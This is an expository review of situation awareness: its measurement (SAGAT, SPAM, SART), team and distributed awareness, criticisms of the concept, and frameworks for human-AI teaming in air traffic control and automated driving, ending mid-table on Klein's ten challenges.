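Before testing anyone's situation awareness, an analyst has to decide what the person needs to be aware of. In Endsley's method, goal-directed task analysis, the analyst first interviews experienced staff about their goals, then lists the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires at the three levels. The aim is to find out what the person would ideally know, so the analyst does not start from what the current screen shows.

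In the example of the two airliners, the controller's goal is to prevent collisions, and one decision under that goal is whether either aircraft must change course or height.

| Level | Information the decision requires | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceive | Position, height, speed, heading and current instructions of each aircraft | Same height; 40 and 44 miles from the crossing point; 8 miles a minute each |
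| 2. Understand | Whether the aircraft are following their instructions, and whether their routes conflict | Both are; the routes cross at right angles |
| 3. Project | How close they will come if nobody intervenes, and when | Under 3 miles, in about five minutes |

The last row requires a calculation. After *t* minutes, the eastbound aircraft is 40 − 8*t* miles from the crossing point and the northbound one is 44 − 8*t* miles from it. Because the routes meet at right angles, Pythagoras gives the distance between the aircraft:

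*d*(*t*) = √[(40 − 8*t*)² + (44 − 8*t*)²]

The distance between the aircraft is smallest at *t* = 5.25. The eastbound aircraft is then 2 miles past the crossing point and the northbound one is 2 miles short of it, so they are √8 ≈ 2.8 miles apart. The usual minimum for aircraft at the same height on this kind of route is 5 miles, so the controller has about 4.9 minutes to act before they breach it. An experienced controller would probably judge this by eye.

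Designers can use the same table to choose what to display, and researchers can turn its rows into test questions. The table's quality depends on the goals that the experts name, and controllers who describe their present job may leave out goals that would arise if new software took over part of it. The table also lists everything the decision could require, without ranking the items for a busy moment when the controller can check only two.

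### Three scores for one controller

Suppose a controller is handling these two airliners and eight other aircraft in a simulator. The northbound flight originally had permission to turn west before the crossing point. A colleague cancelled the turn, but the controller missed the change and thinks the two routes won't meet. Her picture of the traffic is otherwise correct.

**SAGAT**, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, is Endsley's own measure. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the controller cannot predict, blanks the screens, asks questions drawn from the task analysis and compares the answers with the simulator's record. Suppose there are two questions for each level. The controller correctly gives the aircraft's positions and heights (level 1). She knows which aircraft are climbing but wrongly says that the two routes do not cross (level 2). She knows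 which aircraft will leave her sector next but does not foresee the conflict (level 3). She has answered four of the six questions correctly, or 67%.

A single percentage does not show that one of the controller's errors could lead to a collision. Comparing her answers question by question is better, and here it shows that she could see the aircraft well but misunderstood where one of them was going. The projection question has to ask what would happen if nobody intervened, because a controller who spots a conflict and turns one aircraft away prevents the conflict.

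Critics of SAGAT object that the freeze disrupts the work and that blank screens turn the questions into a memory test. Air traffic controllers, for example, do not need to remember an aircraft's height when they can read it at any time. Experimenters also cannot use SAGAT in a working control room, because they cannot freeze the work there.

The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed **SPAM**, the Situation Present Assessment Method. The controller keeps working with all her displays on. The experimenter calls her and records how long she takes to accept the question, then how long she takes to answer it. The delay before she accepts is a sign of how busy she is. A fast, correct answer suggests that she either knew it or knew where to look.

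Suppose the experimenter asks whether the two airliners will come too close. The controller accepts the question after 3 seconds, checks the northbound flight's route, sees that its turn has gone and answers "yes" after another 11 seconds, compared with her usual 5. The slow answer shows that she did not have the information ready. But the question has also alerted her to the conflict, so asking it has changed the awareness it was meant to measure. Busy controllers may also put off questions, so experimenters get the fewest answers when awareness is under the most strain.

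**SART**, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is a self-rating. Its developer, R. M. Taylor of the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine, avoided choosing a definition by asking aircrew what distinguished their own experiences of good and poor awareness. Their answers fell into three groups, from which he took the ten scales. People rate each scale from 1 to 7, and the researcher combines the totals:

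SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation is. Supply covers the person's alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation is. Scores can run from −14 to 46.

Our controller thinks things are going well. Her ratings total 10 for demand, 20 for supply and 18 for understanding, which gives a score of 18 − (10 − 20) = 28. This is well above the middle of the range, although she is five minutes away from a serious incident. Her ratings cannot reflect the missing cancellation because she does not know about it. Oddly, her score would also rise to 33 if the sky were quieter and she rated demand at 5, even with no better understanding of the traffic.

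Taylor and his colleague S. J. Selcon recognized that good situation awareness includes knowing what one does not know, but SART's scales do not test for this.

Endsley compared the measures in two meta-analyses, which combine results from earlier studies. In 2020 she found that people's ratings of their own awareness often differ from their scores on objective tests. In 2021 she found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well, but that SAGAT was more sensitive to differences between conditions. She also concluded that SAGAT's freezes did less harm than critics feared. Endsley developed SAGAT and founded SA Technologies, a company that specialises in situation awareness, so independent researchers should check these comparisons.

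The general claim that measured awareness is related to performance has better support. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, cites 47 studies in which Endsley found that awareness predicted performance, in fields that include military aviation. The report gives no figure for studies that looked for this link and failed to find it, so the 47 studies show that the link is widespread but not how reliable it is.

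According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), testers of new military systems often have to show that a system maintains or improves situation awareness, but they have no standard way of measuring it. SAGAT is a reasonable choice in a simulator, and SPAM in work that cannot stop. SART is useful alongside either of them because the two scores together can reveal a controller who is confident and wrong, such as one who scores 28 on SART but misses the decisive question on SAGAT.

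### Who knows what in a team?

In the invented case, the controller did not know that a colleague had cancelled the turn. Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her responsibilities require. By that standard the team failed, even though one member had the information.

Shared situation awareness is narrower and covers only what several team members all need to know. The controller who talks to the pilots does not need to know every detail of her colleague's telephone calls with neighbouring sectors, but both need to know where the northbound flight is going. Endsley and William Jones identified four things that help people share this knowledge: a clear list of what they need to share, devices such as common displays, similar mental models, and good working habits such as stating who is responsible for what.

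Team members can agree and still be wrong, as the officers of the Royal Majesty were about their ship's position. An analyst therefore has to compare team members' answers with the facts as well as with each other.

The psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues were more interested in how teams reach this state. In their 1995 account, each member's knowledge feeds into team processes such as communication, which in turn change what each member knows. Adding up what individuals know would miss this exchange. An analyst using this account would study when the colleague could have mentioned the cancelled turn, and whether the controller would have challenged a message that did not fit her picture.

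In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a more radical theory, distributed situation awareness, in which the whole system of people and equipment holds the awareness. The parts of the system have different goals and so need different information, which must be compatible but not identical. They exchange it through transactions, such as spoken messages, sounds, symbols or changes on a display. When one part loses awareness, another can compensate.

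The theory draws on Edwin Hutchins's studies of airline cockpits, where no single pilot can remember and act on all the information about an aircraft. Pilots rely on instruments and procedures to hold much of it until they need it. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* compares such a system to a network in which it does not matter who owns a piece of information, as long as it reaches the right place at the right time. In the invented case, the failure was in the transaction, because nothing brought the cancellation to the controller's attention.

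Now suppose that the colleague is a computer program that cancels turns and predicts conflicts. Each theory gives the designer a different job.

| Theory | What success means | What the designer must do when one member is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Team awareness (Endsley) | Each member knows what its role requires | List what the controller and the program each need, and give the controller whatever she needs even if the program has it too |
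| Shared awareness (Endsley and Jones) | Members agree on what they all need to know | Find out where the program's picture differs from the controller's, and show her the difference |
| Team processes (Salas and colleagues) | Members keep updating one another | Let the controller correct the program as well as receive its messages |
| Distributed awareness (Stanton and colleagues) | Compatible information reaches each part in time | Decide which information the program can hold alone, and what should trigger a message |

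Distributed awareness suits machines well because it does not require a computer and a person to represent the world in the same way. The controller also does not have to follow everything the program does. But a designer may leave too much to the program, and if it fails, the controller has to take over without information that she had not needed until then. A designer who relies on one part of the system to compensate for another has to check that the compensating part would have enough information to do so.

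In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that a display is a source of awareness, but only someone who makes decisions can have it. She also objects that if awareness belongs to the system, information only has to exist somewhere in the system for it to count as aware. This second objection applies to a careless version of the theory, because in Stanton's version the system fails when information does not reach the part that needs it.

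The dispute over the word "awareness" matters less for AI systems that keep their own record of their surroundings. The National Academies committee says that such systems will need models of the situation, their human teammates and their own limits, and that this "self-awareness" does not imply consciousness. A designer can ask what the program has recorded, how old the record is and whether the controller can check it, without deciding whether the program is aware.

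In 2023 Endsley divided what a person working with AI needs to be aware of into three areas. **Taskwork** awareness covers the job itself, such as the positions of the aircraft. **Agent** awareness covers what the AI system is doing and what it can do, for example whether it can predict conflicts in a thunderstorm. **Teamwork** awareness covers how the work is currently divided, including who is responsible for the northbound flight. Each area has its own levels of awareness. A controller may perceive that the program has stopped giving alerts (level 1), wrongly take this to mean that there are no conflicts (level 2) and expect an alarm that will not come (level 3).

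Older automation also required some of this awareness. The crew of flight 401, for example, needed to know that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. Teamwork becomes harder to follow when responsibility can shift between person and machine during the job. The division does not list what an AI system must know about the person. The National Academies include this knowledge, and Gao and colleagues made it part of their model of awareness in human-AI teams.

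### Is the concept circular?

Loss of situation awareness is a circular explanation for an error when the error is the only evidence of the loss. For example, an investigator might say that a controller let two aircraft come too close because she lost situation awareness, and then give the error as the only evidence that she lost it.

In *Situation Awareness*, the psychologist John Flach (1995) warned that treating awareness as an object inside a person's head risks presenting it as the cause of itself. He considered this view a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would obstruct research. He still thought the term could usefully describe a phenomenon, whose causes researchers should then look for in the design of the system.

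Some early evidence for the concept's importance is open to this objection. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, by Salas, Prince and colleagues, cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found lack of situation awareness to be the leading cause. If the reviewers inferred the lack of awareness from the mishaps, their count does little to explain why the mishaps happened.

SAGAT avoids this circular reasoning because the experimenter records the controller's answers before the outcome and compares them with the simulator's record. Her answers may then turn out to be unrelated to how well she separates the aircraft. Accident investigators can sometimes find independent evidence too. The voice recorder on flight 401 captured the crew discussing the light, which shows where their attention was without relying on the crash.

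Dekker and Hollnagel took the criticism further in 2004. *Human factors and folk models* identifies three faults in the field's popular explanations: they replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, nobody can prove them false, and people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. The paper's main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of people to stop checking a reliable machine, but Dekker and Hollnagel thought situation awareness was open to the same criticism.

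Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust have a large base of empirical research. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, model them on computers and distinguish them from performance. Critics have answered that the size of a literature proves little, since people who adopt a concept will keep producing data about it.

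The charge of relabelling does not hold against the three-level model, because the model separates the controller's correct picture of where the aircraft are from her mistake about where one of them is going. Mistakes about present and future positions have different remedies. A clearer screen would not have helped her, but an alert about the cancelled turn might have.

Specific predictions from Endsley's model are easier to falsify than the model as a whole. For example, a study could show that a display of future flight paths does not improve answers to level 3 questions. But Endsley allows that people with good awareness may perform badly and people with poor awareness may do well by luck, so any weak link between awareness and performance can be explained afterwards. A firmer test would require researchers to state in advance how strong the link should be for a given task and what result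 would count against their prediction.

Endsley's 2015 paper attributes much of the criticism to misreadings of her model. For instance, critics had wrongly described it as a linear sequence, although in the model goals and expectations influence what people perceive. Wickens, in a comment the same year also titled *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the misreadings and strongly endorsed the concept. He added that level 3 deserved more attention because it is important and difficult.

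Her reply is weaker on the question of who decides what a person should have known, which Hitchcock raised at the 1993 conference. Tests of awareness compare a controller's picture with the experimenter's, which assumes that the experimenter's picture is right. Even an aircraft's altitude depends on whether one measures from the ground or from sea level. Everyone can agree on a convention for altitude beforehand, but it is harder to settle in advance what a situation means, and harder still for an investigator who already knows how it ended. The best protection against this is Smith and Hancock's demand that someone set the task and its standards first, which is much easier to meet in a simulator than in an accident inquiry.

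The strongest complaint today is that the concept has been overextended. In 2013 a Canadian court convicted a ferry's navigating officer of criminal negligence after the ship ran aground and sank, and two passengers died. The prosecution had argued that he neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness, which dismayed some human factors researchers. Endsley defined situation awareness as a state of knowledge, but the prosecution treated it as a standard of conduct that a person can be blamed for breaking.

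*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to an article by Dekker, defends the concept by arguing that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. This shifts attention to why information failed to reach someone, but it goes too far if it discourages investigators from finding out what that person knew, which they also need to know. In the invented case, a useful report would state that the controller did not know about the cancelled turn, that her colleague did, and that no message or display brought it to her attention, and it would gain nothing from adding the phrase "loss of situation awareness".

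## How are the two theories combined with the theory of software agents?

Wei Xu, Zaifeng Gao and colleagues combined joint cognitive systems theory and Endsley's model of situation awareness with the theory of software agents so that analysts could describe the person and the machine in the same terms. Joint cognitive systems theory covers how well a team keeps control but little of what each member knows, and Endsley's model describes only people. For example, an investigator who asks why a controller never learned that a turn had been cancelled has to trace the information through people and equipment. If an AI system cancelled the turn, the investigator also has to describe what that system had detected and predicted.

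After Xu's 2021 proposal, *New paradigmatic orientations and research agenda of human factors science* (Xu, Gao and Ge, 2022) presented the combination as a diagram with seven features and credited it to another 2022 paper that Xu wrote alone. *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2024) explained the framework to designers and applied it to cars. HCAI, or human-centred AI, is an approach to design that aims to strengthen people's abilities and keep them in charge.

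### What each theory supplies

Joint cognitive systems theory supplies the unit of analysis, such as a driver and the software of a partly automated car. Stronger automatic braking could make this pair perform worse if drivers no longer knew when the car would brake.

The framework uses situation awareness theory to describe each member. It applies Endsley's three levels to the person and three matching stages to the machine.

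Agent theory justifies describing the machine separately. Xu and Gao rely on Wooldridge and Jennings, whose four properties describe how an agent behaves but not how it decides what to do. In 2023 Gao and colleagues drew on one account of how agents decide, the belief-desire-intention model, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described in 1995.

In this model, beliefs are an agent's information about the world, which may be wrong or out of date. Desires are the outcomes it is set to prefer, and these can conflict. Intentions are the outcomes it has committed to, together with plans for reaching them.

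For example, a hospital robot may have to deliver a blood sample and also need to recharge. It has a stored belief that the lift works, so it commits to the delivery and plans to use the lift. When it finds the lift out of order, it corrects the belief, keeps the intention and switches to a plan that uses the ramp. If the deadline for the sample passes, it drops the intention and goes to recharge. The robot would make little progress if it reconsidered everything at each step, but it has to reconsider sometimes to avoid waiting at the broken lift.

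A programmer can read such a robot's list of beliefs to see why it went to the lift. Many current AI systems learn their behaviour from data and have no such list, so nobody can check a description of their beliefs this way.

### Two matching chains and an interface

Suppose a partly automated car is travelling at 90 km/h at night. A lorry with flashing hazard lights has stopped 100 metres ahead, partly in the car's lane. The framework describes what happens in the driver and in the car in three stages each. In 2025, Gao and colleagues named the machine's stages sensing, reasoning and forecasting.

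| Stage | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Perception / sensing | Sees flashing lights | Detects a stationary object 100 metres ahead |
| Comprehension / reasoning | Realises that a lorry has broken down | Classifies the object as a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane |
| Projection / forecasting | Expects that the lorry's driver may step into the road | Calculates that it will reach the lorry in four seconds |

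In both chains, as in Endsley's model, information moves up and down, and the results of an action feed back into the next round. Xu and colleagues call the two chains "heterogeneous isomorphic", meaning that they are different kinds of thing with the same structure.

A cognitive interface connects the chains and carries information both ways through displays, speech, gestures and sensors that monitor the driver. In the example, the car has the exact time to impact, and the driver has thought of a person on the road. A good interface would show the driver that the car is about to brake and let the driver slow it further without explaining why.

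In the framework, the driver and the car also share trust, decisions and control. For control, Gao and colleagues distinguish cooperation, in which the car manages the speed while the driver steers, from shared control in the narrow sense, in which both act on the steering wheel at once. Trust is harder to share because the car must also trust the driver. Gao and colleagues expect it to do this by monitoring the driver's intentions and emotional state, but "trust" overstates what the car can usefully produce, which is an estimate of whether the driver is fit to take over.

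The person has final authority. Xu and Gao describe humans as the leaders of human-AI teams, and Xu and colleagues specify that the person makes the final decision in an emergency. This rule comes from human-centred AI, which in Xu's version means that designers should consider people, technology and ethics together. None of the three source theories requires the rule. Joint cognitive systems theory, for instance, is concerned with whether the pair keeps control, whoever makes the final decision.

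Gao's team also allows exceptions to humans' final authority. Their 2023 paper calls for mechanisms to stop a suicidal pilot or a drunk driver from exerting "excessive control", and the 2025 chapter mentions control locks. When a car blocks a drunk driver's commands, the people who wrote that rule are overruling the driver. A designer who promises that humans will have final authority should therefore say which humans, and in which circumstances.

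### Wider systems and later versions

In their 2022 paper, Xu and colleagues placed the pair of one person and one machine inside a human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem, in which many such pairs interact. For a car, this includes other vehicles, roadside sensors and a traffic control centre, whose staff might take over remotely if the driver collapsed. The ecosystem sits within an intelligent sociotechnical system, which adds matters such as traffic law, driver skills and public trust. An analyst can therefore draw the boundary of a joint cognitive system around the pair, the ecosystem or the sociotechnical system.

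Later versions described the relationship differently. In 2025, Gao and colleagues drew on leadership research to consider whether an AI system could share leadership with people, as members of a human team sometimes do. They concluded that it could share only responsibilities, because AI lacks the intentions, ethical judgement and broad understanding that human leadership depends on. In the same year, Xu wrote of "human-AI collaborative interaction" and again insisted on human authority. He listed joint cognitive systems, ecosystems and sociotechnical systems as research paradigms for the field.

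### The Agent Teaming Situation Awareness model

The framework puts shared awareness between the person and the agent but does not explain how it forms. In 2023, Gao and colleagues addressed this with their Agent Teaming Situation Awareness model, which consists of a cycle for the person, a similar cycle for the AI system, a cycle for the team, and an exchange that links them.

Each individual cycle is a version of Smith and Hancock's perceptual cycle, made up of a mental model, action and the world. Only the active part of the mental model counts as situation awareness. A driver may know that ice forms first on bridges without thinking of it on a dry road. The knowledge becomes part of the driver's awareness when a bridge on a cold morning brings it to mind.

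The diagram shows the AI system's mental model and actions with dashed outlines because engineers can change them even after the system has gone into service. The extent of the mental model represents autonomy, and the extent of the action represents automation. For example, a car that can steer, brake and accelerate but misreads roadworks has a lot of automation but too little autonomy.

The team cycle has three parts as well:

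- **Teaming understanding** covers the team, the task and the means of communication. Knowledge of the team includes each member's beliefs, desires and intentions, and temporary conditions such as tiredness.
- **Teaming control** covers who makes up for whose weaknesses and how the members divide the work. The division can take five forms, which the model borrows from the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc. The machine may sharpen the person's perception, check the person's actions against a standard, act on the same controls at the same time, take over one function, or do everything.
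- **The world** is the environment that all members share. It limits what they can do, and their actions change it.

The exchange, called the transactive part, comes from the theory of distributed awareness. Each member passes on what the team needs and can leave out the rest.

Gao's team illustrates the model with a driver who watches a film while the car drives. The driver and the car agree about who is driving and what the task is, but not about communication, because the car's software has no record that the film is occupying the driver's eyes and ears. When the car detects a hazard, it warns the driver with lights and sound, which the driver does not notice.

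By the time the driver responds, the car has predicted what will happen and can pass this on through a voice message or a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. The driver takes over, but driver and car steer together for a while because someone who has just looked up from a film needs time to recover. Once both have registered that the hazard has passed, the car resumes driving.

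In the example, a test of the driver's awareness would reveal that the driver missed the hazard. The team cycle also points to an earlier fault in communication, which a designer could correct by having the car pause the film or vibrate the seat. However, the choice of car is odd. The example uses adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. The story fits a more capable system that lets the driver look away.

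Gao and colleagues claim that team performance will not suffer, however much the process deteriorates, as long as teaming understanding and teaming control remain good. This would be difficult to test. If researchers judge understanding and control by how well the team performs, the claim is true by definition. They need separate measures, and Gao and colleagues admit that no satisfactory ones exist yet. Freezing a simulation to question the whole team captures only part of its understanding. Another method puts obstacles in the team's way and observes how its members coordinate, but it does not record what changes during the coordination.

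A second claim, that more awareness may not always be better for each member, is easier to test. The paper suggests that a member that mainly supports the other may do better with less information and a lighter workload. An experiment could vary how much information the car gives the driver and measure whether takeovers get worse beyond some point.

### Sharing control of a car

Xu and Gao apply the framework to automated driving in a table, condensed here, that compares current approaches with theirs. The table refers to SAE J3014, the industry standard that ranks driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a person could).

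| Aspect | Current approaches, according to Xu and Gao | What the framework suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | SAE levels focus on what the car can do and assign each function to driver or car | Collaboration, with a division of work that changes as needed |
| Relationship | Designers treat driver and car separately; the car is a tool and the driver mostly supervises | Driver and car are both cognitive agents and share responsibility |
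| Interaction | One-way, with the car responding to the driver | Two-way, through a collaborative interface |
| Design philosophy | Designers typically neglect human-centred design and leave leadership unclear | The person leads, at least up to level 4, and has final control in an emergency |
| Theory | Few theories explain how people and cars drive together | Researchers adapt theories of human teams |

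The SAE levels leave out how the driver and the car coordinate, but a fixed division of work helps drivers, police and insurers know who is responsible at any moment. If the division keeps changing, the driver has one more thing to keep track of. A designer could use the levels to assign responsibility and the framework to study what happens within each level.

Xu and Gao hope to free drivers from a supervisory role that people cannot sustain. Keeping drivers involved in driving may achieve this, but it also removes some of the rest that makes automation attractive. A driver with final authority must in any case know enough about the road to recognise when to use that authority.

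The description of interaction in current cars as one-way is too sweeping, because some cars already check whether the driver is holding the wheel or looking at the road. The framework is more useful for asking what the car does with this information. For example, if the driver is looking at a phone, the car could warn earlier about the stopped lorry.

For level 5, Xu and Gao give remote control over a 5G mobile network as an example of final human control in an emergency. The remote operator would have only seconds to understand a scene they had not been watching. Xu and Gao also state that cars up to level 4 still require a driver to take part. Under the standard, however, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without a driver's help in the conditions it was designed for, and some taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In such a taxi, it is not obvious whether the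 leader is the passenger or someone at the operating company.

There are more theories for this purpose than the table implies. Hollnagel's layers of control and the interdependence analysis from coactive design both apply to driving. Studying human teams may still raise useful questions, such as how pilots confirm who is flying the aircraft, but designers would have to check whether the answers suit an automated partner that cannot explain itself as a pilot can.

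Each row of the framework raises good questions, but a designer needs experiments to determine how early the car should warn and which functions should change hands at what speed.

### Why model the agent on the person?

Xu and Gao give three main reasons. Engineers could use the human model as a reference architecture, a general plan for building agents, and so apply findings from cognitive science about human thinking. Treating agents as team members also gives developers a goal, although Xu and Gao concede that current systems are "far from meeting the criteria for effective teammates". Finally, researchers could draw on decades of work on human teams to study awareness, trust and decisions between a person and a machine.

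Gao and colleagues add that earlier models usually described the awareness of only one side. With the same structure for both sides, an analyst can compare their awareness stage by stage. In the lorry example, the comparison shows that the car had detected the obstacle but made no allowance for a person on the road. The analyst could have missed this with a model of the driver alone.

The comparison can mislead because the word "reasoning" suggests that the car, like the driver, connects a breakdown with people on the road. Software that labels an object "stopped vehicle" does not make this connection unless its designers or its training provided for it. Some systems also go from camera images to steering commands without separate stages, so an analyst looking for a faulty forecast may find none to inspect. A driver who has learned to think of the car as a human-like partner may expect it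 to notice whatever a careful person would.

Gao's team recognises some of these differences. Their 2023 paper notes that an AI system can give all information equal priority, while people have limited attention, and that engineers can alter an AI system's workings. Xu and Zaifeng Gao have also become more cautious about using human teams as a model. Their 2024 article encourages designers to "mimic mature human-human teamwork", but the 2025 chapter they wrote with other colleagues warns that imitating human teams should not be the aim.

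The symmetry is safest as a checklist of questions. An analyst can ask what the car detected, how it classified the object and what it predicted, and one of the answers may be "nothing". Using the symmetry to design the car or explain its behaviour is much riskier, because none of the three source theories shows that a good machine has to work in the same stages as a person.

### Do the theories fit together?

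Hollnagel and Woods defined a joint cognitive system by what it does, not by what goes on inside its members. Xu and Gao's framework puts the inner workings back and shows the person and the AI system as two information processors with an interface between them. Xu and Gao write that the two function as a whole, but their diagram directs attention to the contents of each box and the messages between them.

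In the operating theatres that Cook and Woods described, an analyst who studied only what the staff and the monitor each perceived, understood and predicted would have missed the work of setting up the "normal" screen.

The combination also lets an analyst use the two theories one after the other, first to find out when the pair lost control and then, using the levels of awareness, to find where information went missing. But this sequence of methods is not yet a single theory. The framework does not specify, for example, when a driver's misunderstanding will push the pair from tactical into opportunistic control.

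Other researchers use situation awareness without building a matching model of the machine. Jinglu Jiang and colleagues, in *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction*, use it to analyse tensions between people and AI systems, such as that between automation and human agency. An analyst can study this tension in a car by asking what drivers need to know to feel and be in control, without deciding whether the car comprehends anything. This approach requires fewer assumptions but is less useful for tracing an error that began in the machine.

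Xu and Gao say the framework needs further work and that researchers should validate it by applying it in various fields. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on human-AI collaboration still lacked specific models that experiments could test, and called the cooperative interface "more conceptual". Some experiments are relevant to individual parts of the framework. The 2025 chapter cites work by Mustafa Demir and colleagues, who found that members' expectations of what their teammates need to know are important for building team awareness, whether the teammate is a person or a machine. This supports the idea of an exchange between members, but it would also be expected from Salas's account of human teams.

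A direct test would compare the framework with the alternatives. Researchers could give several design teams the same automated car and ask them to predict where drivers will have trouble taking over. Some teams would use the framework, some the interdependence table from coactive design, and some only Endsley's analysis of the driver's goals. The researchers would then test drivers in a simulator to see which teams predicted the most problems correctly and how many false alarms each team raised.

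## Is the machine a partner or a tool?

Xu and Gao's framework treats the agent as a member of a team, but researchers have long disagreed about whether a machine can be one. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the disagreement to two American computing pioneers. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider described a computer that would work with a person much as a colleague does. Douglas Engelbart wanted to extend the human intellect with better instruments, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and on-screen editing. Licklider did not make equality a condition of partnership, although the review presents his partnership as one of equals. He expected people to set the goals and evaluate the results while the computer did the routine work.

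### Teammates, supertools and partners by function

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming, defends the word "team". It describes team members as having their own roles and depending on one another to reach a common goal. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but neither depends on the soldier, so they are tools. In the rescue effort after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people, search dogs and drones had roles that did depend on one another, and the dogs did not need to search the way a person would.

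The committee rejects the assumption that teammates must have equal abilities, responsibility or authority. It wants a person in charge, because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and work better when they stay engaged. It also considers human-like features in AI systems misleading.

Like Xu and Gao, the committee values the word as a goal for designers and as a link to research on human teams, although it lists as an open question whether models of human teams suit teams that include AI. It adds that teammates back each other up and adapt when conditions change, and that the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable.

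Shneiderman, who rejects the single scale of automation, also rejects the teammate as a design metaphor. He doubts that designers can deliver the perfect helper the word implies, and he expects the metaphor to mislead and disappoint users. He prefers names such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the person's goals and that the person stays in control.

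The committee replies that team membership and control are separate. A ship's captain, for example, commands people who are also teammates. This addresses the worry about control in principle, but it does less to address the worry about expectations, because a user who thinks of a program as a colleague may count on it to mention a problem that any colleague would mention.

The communication researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots would fail as teammates. They compared robots with the requirements for a successful teammate identified in research on human teams, and concluded that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people would find them untrustworthy and reject them. Search dogs are a problem for this argument, since handlers trust them without assuming they think like people. But dogs are an imperfect model for AI, because a handler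 may train with one dog for years, whereas an agent's behaviour can change overnight with a software update.

Xu and Gao treat AI as both a tool and a partner. A navigation app is a tool when a driver looks up an address, and it comes closer to a teammate when it detects a closed road and proposes another route. They point out that some people also hesitated over the phrase "human-computer interaction" when it was new. This is weak support for their view, because people have been right to resist some new metaphors.

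Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *From Consumption to Reflection*, accept that a large language model has no goals or intentions, but they count it as a partner because it changes how a person reasons by reorganising problems, offering alternatives and bringing out hidden assumptions. By that standard a good diagram is also a partner, so the standard cannot distinguish partners from tools.

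It does support studying the person and the machine as one system. In one of their examples, a doctor receives a confident recommendation from a diagnostic program, mistakes a probability for a certainty and does not check whether the patient has a condition that rules out the treatment. An analyst who tested only the program would miss the doctor's part in the error.

### O'Neill's criteria for a human-autonomy team

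Researchers who want to compare experiments need a rule for deciding which ones involve a team. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, lists the criteria that he and his colleagues used to select 76 studies:

- The team has two or more members who work interdependently toward a common goal.
- At least one member is an autonomous agent.
- The agent has a unique role in the team and some degree of agency, meaning that it can make decisions and act on them.

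The researchers set the minimum for agency at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts once the person approves. Their full definition also requires that people recognise the agent as a team member with a distinct role.

A high level of autonomy does not by itself make a machine a partner. The phone that updates itself at midnight reaches level 6, but it and its owner have no joint task, so they are not a team. It is harder to establish whether people recognize the machine as a team member, and O'Neill acknowledges that the studies did not always make this clear. He also notes that the research took place in laboratories, where newly formed student teams did simulated tasks with little at stake.

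Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object to the term "autonomy", which could refer to the person, the machine or the relationship between them. They also think O'Neill's team focused on what the machine can do and neglected how team members support one another.

### What joint activity demands

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic requirements, observability and directability, which coactive design later included. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people do when they work together and sets out four demands that apply to every party.

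An agreement to work together, which the paper calls the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. The parties commit to some shared goals, put aside some of their own short-term aims and repair misunderstandings. Anyone who wants to drop out must signal it. Drivers on a public road have such an agreement. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving.

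**Mutual predictability** and **directability** mean much the same as in coactive design. Team members become predictable to one another by working together, and organisations with high staff turnover use written procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience.

**Common ground** is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Klein's team watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to check. The National Academies note that some researchers have found common ground hard to apply and lacking in measures. Because it is close to shared situation awareness, an analyst can test it with the questions researchers already use for shared awareness.

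Klein and colleagues then set designers ten challenges. The table sorts the challenges by the demand that each serves most directly. The examples concern an imaginary agent that works with a clinic's receptionist to rebook appointments after a doctor falls ill.

| Demand | Challenge for the agent | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1. Enter into the agreement and help maintain common ground | It warns the receptionist if it cannot finish the job |
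| Agreement | 7. Negotiate goals | It asks whether short waits or seeing the usual doctor matters more |
| Agreement | 8. Plan collaboratively | It lets her change a half-finished plan |
| Agreement | 10. Keep the cost of coordination down | It asks one question about forty similar bookings |
| Predictability | 2. Model the other parties' intentions and actions | It registers that she has begun phoning urgent patients herself |
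| Predictability | 3. Be predictable, and predict others | It moves patients in an order that she can anticipate |
| Directability | 4. Accept direction | It stops rebooking children when she says she will do it |
| Common ground | 5. Reveal status and intentions | It shows whom it has moved and whom it will move next |
| Common ground | 6. Interpret signals | It treats a run of rejected bookings as a sign that something is wrong |
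| Common ground | 9. Help manage attention | It points out the one patient whose prescription runs out this week |

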